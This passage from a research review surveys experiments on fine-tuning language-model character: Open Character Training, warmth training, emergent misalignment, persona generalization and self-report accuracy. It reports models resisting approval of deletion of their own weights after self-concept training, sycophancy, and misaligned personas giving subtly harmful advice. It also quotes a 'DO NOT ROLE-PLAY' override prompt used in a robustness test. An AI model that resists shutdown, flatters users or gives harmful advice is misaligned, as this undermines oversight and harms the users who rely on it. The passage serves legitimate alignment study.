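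Nie and colleagues then had the models judge personal conflicts described on Reddit. For five of the seven values with enough cases, all three models moved toward the verdict expected of someone who cares less about that value. The average gain was 5 to 19 points, depending on the model, on a scale where a complete reversal of the verdict counts as 200. Conformity training lowered the survey ratings but didn't move the verdicts in the expected direction. How far the training carried over depended on the wording of the statements as well as on the value. Rewording the conformity statements to describe actions instead of restraint made the average gain slightly positive in all three models. For three other values, rewording the statements to describe restraint instead of actions reduced the effect.

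The models were also tested in interactive text games, which are less like a survey. Training that lowered achievement ratings reduced game scores in all three models, as expected. Training that lowered power ratings also reduced game scores in two of the models but raised them in Qwen3 8B, so the change clearly depended on which value was trained only in Qwen3 8B.

Researchers can test for a general shift toward bad answers by training models on self-descriptions that are equally negative but differ in content. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events. Each training set expressed one belief: that the speaker is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the positive counterpart of one of these. The trained models then chose among statements that matched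 their training in tone, whether positive or negative. They picked the trained belief 46% to 52% of the time, and would have picked it 33% of the time if only tone had mattered. Training on neutral reactions didn't reproduce the effect.

The trained beliefs also affected behavior in tasks unlike the training data. Models trained to see themselves as incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained to see themselves as capable, on factual questions that both groups could answer. Models trained to see themselves as worthless were less likely to state their own needs. Of the 17 behavioral measures, only these two matched the predictions in every set of models. Several others changed with the positive or negative tone of the training, regardless of which belief was trained.

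Wu and colleagues' models showed only that general shift on standard rating scales, even though the models' choices among statements were more specific. The rating format could therefore also have caused some of the overlap between traits in Lulla and colleagues' inventory scores.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, found an even more selective effect. They trained five open models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or its current running process, and filtered out any preferences or intentions. After being trained to identify with their weights, models refused to approve deleting those weights 45 percentage points more often. Across the five self-concepts, refusals rose by 8 to 52 points when a proposal would end the thing the model identified with. When a proposal would end something else, refusals fell in 14 of 20 comparisons.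 The models were still choosing between labeled options, and the training statements had defined what would count as the model's end, so they needed only a short inference to choose an answer.

A repeat of the dark-trait experiment could add a control like the one Nie and colleagues used, and another model trained to endorse unpleasant statements unrelated to manipulation or callousness. It could also randomize the option letters and use a prompt format that never appeared in training, as in a test described in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Swapping the payoffs in the message game would show whether a model responds to them.

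The most informative tests would reward a self-interested player for behaving well. Against a tit-for-tat opponent in a five-round prisoner's dilemma, a Machiavellian player should cooperate until the last round and then defect. A model that had only learned to give bad answers would probably defect from the start and earn fewer points.

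## Models trained on conversations and tested on preferences and advice

Training a model on conversations can change the substance of its answers as well as their tone. Models trained to sound warm made more errors on factual and medical questions and accepted users' false beliefs more often than before training. Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to warmth, because training on similar conversations in a neutral tone also lowers accuracy. Li and colleagues told their models which character to play in the questionnaire tests, but the trained models in the main experiments here received no such instruction.

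### Open Character Training, step by step

AI companies use a process called character training to give their assistants traits such as curiosity, but they don't publish the full details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version and used it to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on 11 personas: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" (candid and devoted to humanity's good) and misaligned (giving harmful advice that looks helpful).

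They first wrote a "constitution" for each persona, a list of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the loving persona begins "I consistently speak with kindness".

They then trained the model with DPO. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution in its instructions and answered a large set of user messages in character. The model in training answered the same messages without the constitution. DPO treated GLM 4.5 Air's answers as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected. Some messages came from a general dataset, and others suited a particular persona. In one message for the misaligned persona, the user asks whether to lend $1,000 to a sister who will probably waste it.

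In the last stage, the model produced its own training data. It wrote 10,000 reflections on its character, in forms such as a diary entry or an encyclopedia-style biography, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then ran SFT on this material. They removed the constitution from the training examples, so the model had to learn to stay in character without instructions to do so.

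The DPO stage trains the model's answers to users, and the last stage mostly trains its self-description. A test of the finished model can't separate the effects of the two stages, but Maiya and colleagues also ran some tests on the models after DPO alone.

The amount and wording of the training text may also matter. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a Gemma model improved only after more than about 2 million tokens of character training. The paper also suggests writing constitutions that describe who the model is instead of giving rules for particular situations. Maiya and colleagues wrote their constitutions this way and used about 14 million tokens of training for each model and persona.

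### Preferences inferred from replies

Maiya and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on self-reports, so they tested "revealed preferences". In the system prompt, they gave the model two traits drawn at random from a list of 144, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to pick one and reply in that manner without revealing the choice. The model then answered a real user message, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which of the two traits the reply showed.

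They collected 25,000 judgments for each test. Each trait therefore appeared about 350 times, but any particular pair met only two or three times. To rank all the traits, they used Elo scores, which were developed for chess. If traits A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Suppose "gentle" has a score of 1,000 and "arrogant" has 1,100. The expected chance that the judge picks "gentle" is 1/(1 + 10^0.25), or 0.36. If the judge does pick it, the score for "gentle" rises by K × (1 − 0.36), where K sets the size of each step, and the score for "arrogant" falls by the same amount. With K = 32, a common value in chess, the change is about 20 points, so the scores become 1,020 and 1,080. If the judge had picked "arrogant", the scores would have moved by only about 12 points, because that result was more likely.

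Before training, Qwen more often chose to be methodical and formal, Llama colloquial, and Gemma excitable or even anxious. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings was 0.44. It rose to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution, and the scores also became more spread out.

All three models had learned from the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, so they could have become more alike by imitating how it plays a loving assistant. The wider spread of scores also raises the correlation by itself.

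Maiya and colleagues also found that training lowered the scores of opposing traits, although the constitutions focus on desired behavior. For example, the loving and flourishing constitutions both made arrogance less preferred. The researchers conclude that the models learned the spirit of the constitution. But some Elo scores had to fall, since every point one trait gains comes from another, so the useful evidence is which traits fell. The drop in arrogance after loving training does suggest that the model learned something coherent.

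The word "preference" may be too strong for what the test measures. If a model trained to be loving writes gently whatever its instructions are, it would seem to choose "gentle" over "technical" every time, even if it had never compared them. This would be a real change in how the model writes, but not evidence of a choice. And when a model does choose, it chooses between trait names, so an association between the words "loving" and "gentle" would be enough to produce the result, much as a persona prompt can lead a model to pick the move called "Cooperate".

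Choices between concrete options avoid that problem. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) applied a different form of character training to gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, using a constitution that favored certain cheeses and American companies. The trained models almost always picked the listed cheese and the American company, which the original model rarely did. When asked why, a version that had learned the preferences as assigned rules cited its constitution, while one that had learned them as an expression of its values cited benefits to America. Training changed both the choices and the explanations, but the constitution specified these preferences, so the result doesn't show that training a broad trait such as kindness would change choices the constitution doesn't list.

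### Attempts to break the character

Maiya and colleagues next tested whether the models would keep their personas when told to drop them. Each model answered 500 prompts with an added line such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A small classifier predicted which of the 11 personas had produced each reply. Models with a persona prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering worked well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The trained models stayed in character best on average, and the full method did better than DPO alone.

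The comparison is a little unfair to prompting. One of the added lines is an instruction to ignore any previous stylistic instructions. A prompted persona is such an instruction, so a model that drops it is following the new instruction. A trained model has no earlier instruction to ignore, so it keeps its style. Another added line is an instruction to try very hard to respond neutrally, which a real user might reasonably want. A sarcastic model that stays sarcastic after that request has a durable trait, but it is also harder to control.

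In a gentler test without such an instruction, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more". The first reply pulls the trained model back toward the ordinary assistant style. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when every persona is identified correctly, was 0.79 for Llama after DPO alone and 0.95 after both stages. It rose from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. The reflections and self-conversations seem to make the character more persistent, though they also gave the models more training.

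The trained models' replies were also more coherent, as judged by GLM 4.5 Air. It chose them over steered replies in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model, and over prompted replies in 89% for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. The Gemma figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so trained and prompted replies may be equally coherent for that model.

GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, and it may well rate replies that resemble its own as more coherent. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge possible bias and circularity, and recommend human raters and other judges. The classifier in the persistence tests is a separate model, but it learned to recognize personas from replies by the same models, so it mostly measures whether the style persists.

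### When character training changes content

Maiya and colleagues write that character training changes "manner over content". In their example, a user asks where to buy steroids. The sarcastic Llama jokes about the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, the caring one suggests healthier approaches, and the poetic one talks about rivers carving stone, but none names a seller.

That description doesn't fit the misaligned persona. Its constitution favors advice that seems plausible but misleads, so many of the teacher's answers in the DPO data were subtly wrong. After training, Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. In one published reply to a user who has had enough of their husband, the misaligned Llama sounds calm and sympathetic but gives harmful advice, gently questioning whether the marriage is worth continuing. The steroids example shows only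 that the content stayed the same for one question, which the model was already expected to refuse.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested the method independently in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They trained models to play 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, and measured whether the models stood by claims that people of the period believed but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible "aether". In one test, the conversation began with the model stating the claim, and a user then said that many experts disagree and asked whether it was sure. In a second test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim.

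| Training | Model | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 300 in-character answers | Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 70% |
| Open Character Training | Qwen3 8B | 42% | 54% |

A judge rated the SFT models' answers to open questions about their worldview at 87 out of 100 for being in character, compared with 59 for answers produced with a persona prompt. Yet the SFT models usually gave up the persona's beliefs under mild pressure, so a style rating alone would have greatly overstated the effect of the training.

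Sturgeon and colleagues also used DeepSeek V4 as the teacher and Claude models as judges, which removes the main circularity in the original tests. But the persona description stayed in the prompt, so the claims the models defended reflect prompting as well as training. The two methods differed in the amount and kind of training data, so the comparison can't show which difference made the models defend their claims.

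They also used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. On a scale where typical false statements score 0 and true ones score 1, the persona's false beliefs rose by 0.05 after SFT and 0.12 after Open Character Training in Llama. Both shifts are small, so although the models defended most of the claims, the probe still largely classified them as false.

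*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the trained trait also appeared in advice on subjects outside the training data. Models were trained on in-character answers from one domain, then asked about health, careers and car maintenance. Models trained to be sycophantic agreed and deferred too much, and models trained to make things up gave confident fabrications. The malicious trait appeared more weakly.

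### Training models to be warm

The sycophantic and misaligned models learned from examples of bad behavior. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) asked whether training for warmth could have similar effects when the training data was supposed to keep the facts unchanged.

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply to be warmer while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy. The new versions had more empathy, informal language and validation. They then used SFT to train five models on these versions: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. To check that the training worked, they measured whether the models' replies read more like something a friend or mentor would say than something a stranger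 or examiner would say. Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

The original and warm models then answered the same questions in free text. Tests of trivia, common misconceptions and medical knowledge supplied 500 questions each, and another 125 were about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. Ibrahim and colleagues reworded the medical questions to come from a relative of the patient, such as a sibling of a sick 15-year-old, which makes them resemble requests for advice.

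Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The average increase, adjusted for model and task, was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which must describe particular models or conditions, since the average is lower.

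A web page of the same title from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models explain that this is a myth, but a warm model may call coughing an "interesting response" and treat the idea as plausible.

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked the questions with personal remarks added, or with a false belief such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

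| Added to the question | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The 11-point gap on questions with a false belief includes errors the warm models would have made anyway. In the same analysis, the gap was 6.8 points on questions with no added belief or emotion. The warm models did become more sycophantic, but the user's stated belief accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points, and the rest comes from lower accuracy in general.

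Most of these questions have one correct answer, unlike the question of whether to lend money to a brother. Ibrahim and colleagues' main results concern facts, but they also report early evidence that warm models affirm users more in personal situations where the models shouldn't. The distinction between facts and advice hardly matters for medical questions, because a model that gets a fact about a symptom wrong is also giving bad advice.

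### What the cold models rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever trait it targets, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions tested.

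Other checks supported the same conclusion. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did as well on standard tests of knowledge and math, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who ran only those tests could have missed the problem. The warm models also gave shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the originals, but adjusting for length lowered the error increase only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

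Asking the untrained models to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect. Still, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in Qwen and up to 12 in Llama 70B when the user stated a false belief. By contrast, Han and colleagues' agreeable personas barely changed sycophancy on moral dilemmas.

The comparison with cold models doesn't show whether warmth itself is the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues note that warm and cold replies can differ in more than warmth. Cold replies may also be more direct, for example, and directness might protect accuracy. The rewriting could also have changed the content of the messages. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals. If a small share of the other 3,600 or so contained softened corrections, a model would learn to soften corrections from the content of the examples rather than their tone.

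### The neutral-tone challenge

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a control that the warmth study lacked. They built a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites. The table averages their results for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model on the three tests that best match those of Ibrahim and colleagues.

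| Correct answers | Original model | Neutral training | Warm training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Both kinds of training lowered scores by about 6 points, close to the drop that Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth. Shi and colleagues blame a mismatch between the long, varied conversations used in training and the short factual questions in the tests. Maiya and colleagues' results also suggest that accuracy can fall for reasons other than warmth. Their Qwen model with the loving persona lost 7 points on TruthfulQA, but so did the one with the flourishing persona, which is supposed to tell hard truths. Gemma's scores rose slightly with both personas.

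Differences between the studies may explain why the results from the neutral and cold controls seem to contradict each other. GPT-4o wrote the cold replies, while the neutral replies were the old ChatGPT answers, and training a newer model on those older answers could make its own answers worse. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, and their models were smaller, which may make them easier to damage. They tested misconceptions and medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which give a warm model less room to hedge or reassure than free text does.

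Their challenge is weaker for agreement with false beliefs. In their sycophancy test, the original models resisted the user's view only 4% to 6% of the time. Training could hardly have made them more sycophantic, so the test couldn't have detected the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

Shi and colleagues then trained the models on 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely. The warm version lost little accuracy on most tasks, which is less surprising given that the examples came from the training portions of similar datasets. But warm training lowered scores on a test of honesty under pressure in all three models, from 50% to 27% in Llama, 31% to 22% in Qwen and 68% to 55% in DeepSeek. Models trained to vary their tone by task, with firm replies to pressure from users, did better than the warm models in each case. This experiment had no neutral version, and in the earlier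 experiment the warm models were more honest than the neutral ones. Still, the results suggest that a uniformly warm tone can reduce honesty under pressure even when the subject matter of the training examples matches the tests.

The evidence best supports the claim that fine-tuning a model to be warm can make its answers less accurate, which is narrower than the claim in the warmth study's title. Developers who train for warmth should expect to check for lost accuracy. It is uncertain how much of the loss is specific to warmth, because no experiment has trained the same models on neutral, warm and cold replies by the same writer. The increase in agreement with false beliefs is better evidence of a trait effect, because it fits how warm people behave and nobody has reproduced it with neutral training.

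Prompting can also change a model's tone and substance together, though in the opposite direction from trait training. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where the model should correct the user or acknowledge the user's feelings. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt to prioritize accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but seven then failed significantly more often to acknowledge feelings that deserved it.

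### Rewarding consistency with a persona

SFT and DPO train a model on individual replies, but a character also has to stay consistent throughout a conversation. Models that play patients, for example, tend to act cured after a few kind words from the therapist. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B to avoid this. In reinforcement learning, a model produces text, receives a score for it, and becomes more likely to produce text that scores well.

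They defined three measures, all scored by a language model:

- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of the model's lines that fit the persona description.
- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of lines, after the first, that contradict none of the model's earlier ones.
- **Q&A consistency** is how often answers to questions about the persona, inferred from the conversation so far, match the description.

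Suppose a model playing a depressed patient speaks ten lines and is cheerful in the last three. Its prompt-to-line score is 7/10, or 0.70. If each cheerful line contradicts an earlier one, its line-to-line score is 6/9, or 0.67. A patient who was cheerful throughout would score 0 on prompt-to-line consistency and 1 on line-to-line consistency. The untrained Llama showed a similar pattern in casual conversation, where it contradicted itself in less than 1% of its lines but departed from its persona in 38%.

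Abdulhai and colleagues used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward, and training raised it by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients. These must be relative gains, because adding 58.5 points to the untrained model's 62% would exceed 100%. If the starting scores were the same as in their earlier tests, the trained model reached about 98%, 99% and 90%. Its gains lasted in conversations of up to 60 turns. SFT and another preference-training method improved consistency less.

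The main measure was also the training reward, so a large improvement on it was likely. The judge's verdicts matched people's roughly four times out of five, so a model could learn to score well with the judge even where people would disagree. Human raters confirmed the improvement, but on only ten conversations.

The persona description also stayed in the prompt throughout. The training made the model better at playing whatever character it was given, rather than giving it a character of its own. It is more like a remedy for the fading seen in the ADHD personas than a way to make an assistant agreeable. Abdulhai and colleagues also point out that people change their minds, and that the training reward may penalize changes that have a good reason, such as a patient's slow improvement over 60 turns of good therapy.

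## Carry-over between tasks, and from behavior to self-description

A trait that a model learns on one topic usually appears on others, often at a predictable rate. Training a model only on choices can also change how it describes itself, though smaller models tend to learn the choices without learning to report them. These experiments targeted unsafe advice, sycophancy, risk-taking or made-up preferences, so the results apply to the Big Five only by analogy.

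### Emergent misalignment

Much of this work responds to emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff reproduced the effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1. They trained some copies on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then tested the original and fine-tuned models on 320 prompts designed to provoke abuse, stereotypes or harmful advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness averaged 0.07 in the original models, 0.71 after the trivia training and 0.39 after the code training. These are worst-case figures, because only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt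 counted.

One hypothesis is that such training strengthens a broad "evil persona", which affects answers on every subject. If narrow training can have such broad effects by accident, training on agreeable dialogue might also change behavior well beyond dialogue.

### Predicting carry-over from one topic to another

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how far a trained trait spreads. They used SFT to train five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. One training answer tells a beginner skateboarder to start with big sets of stairs and skip the protective gear. They then asked the models about other topics, such as cooking, cybersecurity and DIY repairs, and a language model judged whether each answer was unsafe. They trained other copies to be sycophantic about law or medicine and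 tested them on topics such as finance and sport.

Every trained copy has one rate of unsafe or sycophantic answers on its training topic and another on each new topic. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the learning rate, the amount of data and the length of training, then compared the two rates on a probit scale. The probit of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. On this scale, the two rates fell close to a straight line:

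probit(rate on new topic) ≈ α + β × probit(rate on training topic).

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions and 50% of DIY questions. The probits of these rates are 1 and 0, so if the slope β is 0.8, the intercept α must be −0.8. If a shorter training run produces a medical rate of only 50%, the DIY probit should be −0.8, or a rate of 21%.

For all 14 pairs of topics in the main analysis, a single line fitted to the five models explained at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9). The wide range of learning rates, from 0.00000001 to 0.01, made a strong correlation easier to get, because some copies must have learned almost nothing and others a great deal. In a harder test, which predicted a model left out when fitting the line, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. One model, OLMo-3-7B, also had a much flatter slope than the rest when it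 was trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine (0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66).

Developers often try to limit side effects by restricting how much the weights can change, for example with a smaller adapter. In these experiments, such restrictions moved a model along the line but hardly changed the line's slope, so they reduced unsafe advice on new topics mainly by making the model learn less on the training topic.

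### Changing only the later layers

Choosing which layers to train did change the slope for unsafe advice. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time and left the rest of the model unchanged. Training the last three layers gave a flatter slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of topics. From medicine to DIY, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three.

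A flatter slope helps only once the model has learned the trait well. Suppose the lines for training the first layers and training the last layers crossed where the medical rate is 50% and the DIY rate is 20%. At a medical rate of 93%, the DIY rate would be about 54% after training the first layers and 39% after training the last ones. Below the crossing point, training the last layers would produce more unsafe DIY advice than training the first.

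Sycophancy, by contrast, was about as strong on new topics as on the training topics, regardless of which layers had changed. Agreeableness is a related trait, so a model trained to be agreeable on a few topics might be agreeable on most.

But all of these tests changed only the topic. The task was always to answer a user's question. Changing the task usually reduces carry-over more than changing the topic does, as the research on narrow misbehavior described earlier found. A slope for medicine and finance is therefore weak evidence about whether training on polite dialogue would change a model's offer in a bargaining game.

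### The persona in force during training

Carry-over also depends on the instructions the model is given during training. OpenAI found in 2026 that rewarding metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona had led its chatbot to mention goblins in conversations without that persona. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and tries to explain why some behaviors spread beyond their training context and others don't. It proposes that every model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, which influences all its other personas. In this account, training under instructions close to the default changes the default persona, so the behavior spreads, while training under an unusual persona mostly changes that persona alone.

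They tested this on Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B with four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy and cheating on coding tests. For each behavior, they trained a separate copy of each model under each of 15 system prompts, making 120 copies. They defined the narrowness of a behavior as

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

If a copy mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 50% under the other prompts, its narrowness is 10 points, and the behavior has spread widely.

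Before training, Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. Greater distance correlated with narrower behavior, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. The strength of the correlation varied between behaviors, so they recommend using distance to rank prompts rather than to predict exact rates.

They also reduced the distance directly by training the model to answer ordinary web text under a "Playful Mentor" prompt just as it would by default. When they then trained the model to cheat on coding tests under the same prompt, narrowness was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the first step. For sycophancy, it was 5.6 instead of 26.0. A control that hardly changed the distance also moved narrowness by 7 to 9 points on these two behaviors, up in one case and down in the other. Reducing the distance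 had effects at least twice as large, so noise is unlikely to explain them.

Li and colleagues included trait labels in their training examples, which may have limited how far the traits spread. Zhao and colleagues cite other experiments in which describing a trait in the prompt during training made it appear less elsewhere. This fits the weaker questionnaire results Li and colleagues got without the label. Open Character Training left the constitution out of the training examples, so its traits should spread further. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same trait, but it would be simple to train one copy of a model with the label and one without, then test both without the label.

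### Training choices and asking for a description

The experiments so far tested whether a trained behavior appears elsewhere. Researchers can also train only behavior and then ask the model to describe itself. In the best-known example, *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and others fine-tuned models on choices that always favored the risky option, without telling the models that they were risk-seeking. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes one of these models, which answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. Models trained on insecure code could likewise say that their code was insecure.

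In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on open models. The table shows how often the models correctly described what they had been trained to do. In the word game, the model tries to get another player to say a secret word without saying it first.

| Training | Model | Large adapter, all layers | Smallest adapter, one layer |
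|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 82% | 85% |
| Word game, "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 66% |
| Word game, "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 68% | 56% |

A very small change to the weights was therefore enough to change both the behavior and the description. The changes were specific to each task. In a Qwen model trained separately on risky choices and insecure code, the internal directions for the two tasks were nearly unrelated, and adding one task's direction produced a correct description of the other in only 10% to 22% of answers. This is evidence against a general ability to observe one's own behavior. That rate also serves as a rough baseline, since Bozoukov and colleagues don't report how the untrained models answered.

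The perfect score for risky choices has a simpler explanation than self-knowledge. One of the questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" This is also a choice between two options, like the ones in training, so a model trained to pick the riskier option could answer "risk" without drawing on any knowledge of itself.

### Reports of exact preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used a test that avoids this problem. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each choosing one type of product. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, including ceiling height and floor area. Each attribute has a random weight w between −100 and 100, and Macbeth prefers the condo with the higher total

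w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + ... + w₅a₅,

where each a is the condo's value on one attribute, adjusted to a common scale. Because the weights are random, Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and common sense is no help in guessing.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character, without including the weights each character gave to the attributes of the options. In new conversations, they estimated each model's attribute weights from its choices and separately asked it how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 when the models without the fine-tuning answered the same questions. Priming can't explain the match, because the choices and the reports took place in separate conversations.

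This is much stronger evidence than a one-word answer about risk. However, the models were describing what Macbeth wants, and a model might learn a fact about a character more easily than a fact about itself. Plunkett and colleagues also take no position on whether the models introspect. They point out that, in Betley and colleagues' experiment, the training that made models choose risky options may simply have taught them to call themselves risk-seeking too.

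### When models learn the choices but not the report

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the design with the Qwen3 family and found that the models do not reliably report their weights correctly. In the table, the first column of numbers is the correlation between the target weights and those estimated from the model's choices. The second is the correlation between the estimated weights and the reported ones.

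| Model | Choices match the target | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 4B and 8B | About 0.9 | Below 0 |
| Qwen3 32B, 1,000 training steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 32B, 3,000 training steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The smaller Qwen models learned to choose well but reported weights that tended to be the opposite of the ones they used, and Atkinson and colleagues can't explain why. In the 32B model, the choices improved first and the reports became accurate much later. A developer who stopped training once the behavior looked right could therefore end up with a model whose self-description hadn't changed. The 0.83 figure may be somewhat too high, because Atkinson and colleagues picked the training settings partly for how well the reports matched.

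They also looked for the difference inside the model. As training continued, information about preferences moved to earlier layers, where they suspect the model's existing mechanisms for describing things can use it. To test this, they retrained the 14B model, allowing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers to change. Its reports became markedly more accurate than when all its layers could change.

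Unsafe advice also spread further when training changed early layers. Changes in early layers may affect more of what a model does, including its answers about itself. But the experiments used different traits and models, and nobody has measured both effects in the same model.

### Self-ratings after misalignment and repair

Emergent misalignment is a less artificial trait to test. Vaugrante and colleagues measured how harmful their GPT-4.1 models were, then asked the models to rate their own harmfulness. After retraining the models on correct trivia answers or secure code, they repeated both measurements. The table shows averages over the three model sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

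| Stage | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | Near 0 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79. Training that never mentioned the models' character changed both their behavior and their description of it.

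The trivia results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that has learned to answer questions wrongly might call itself harmful just because that is the wrong answer. The code training avoids this problem, and it also raised self-ratings of harmfulness, but by less.

After the repair, the trivia models' self-ratings fell by more than three quarters, but their harmfulness fell by only about 40%. Most of the remaining harm was in the two smaller models. A developer who relied on self-ratings to check the repair would have greatly overestimated its success.

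### A possible reason that prompts and training differ

These results seem to conflict with those from persona prompts, where models prompted to be agreeable described themselves very differently but were hardly more sycophantic. One possible explanation is that training on choices changes a common cause of choices and self-descriptions, while a persona prompt changes only the self-description.

The best support comes from Atkinson and colleagues, who trained 32 pairs of small adapters on new characters, adding one of each pair to a model that reported its preferences well and the other to a model that didn't. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. In the accurate models, the same layer mattered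 most for both tasks. The two groups overlapped, so a single model's similarity score doesn't reliably show whether its reports are accurate. On average, though, accurate reports depended more on the weights that produced the choices.

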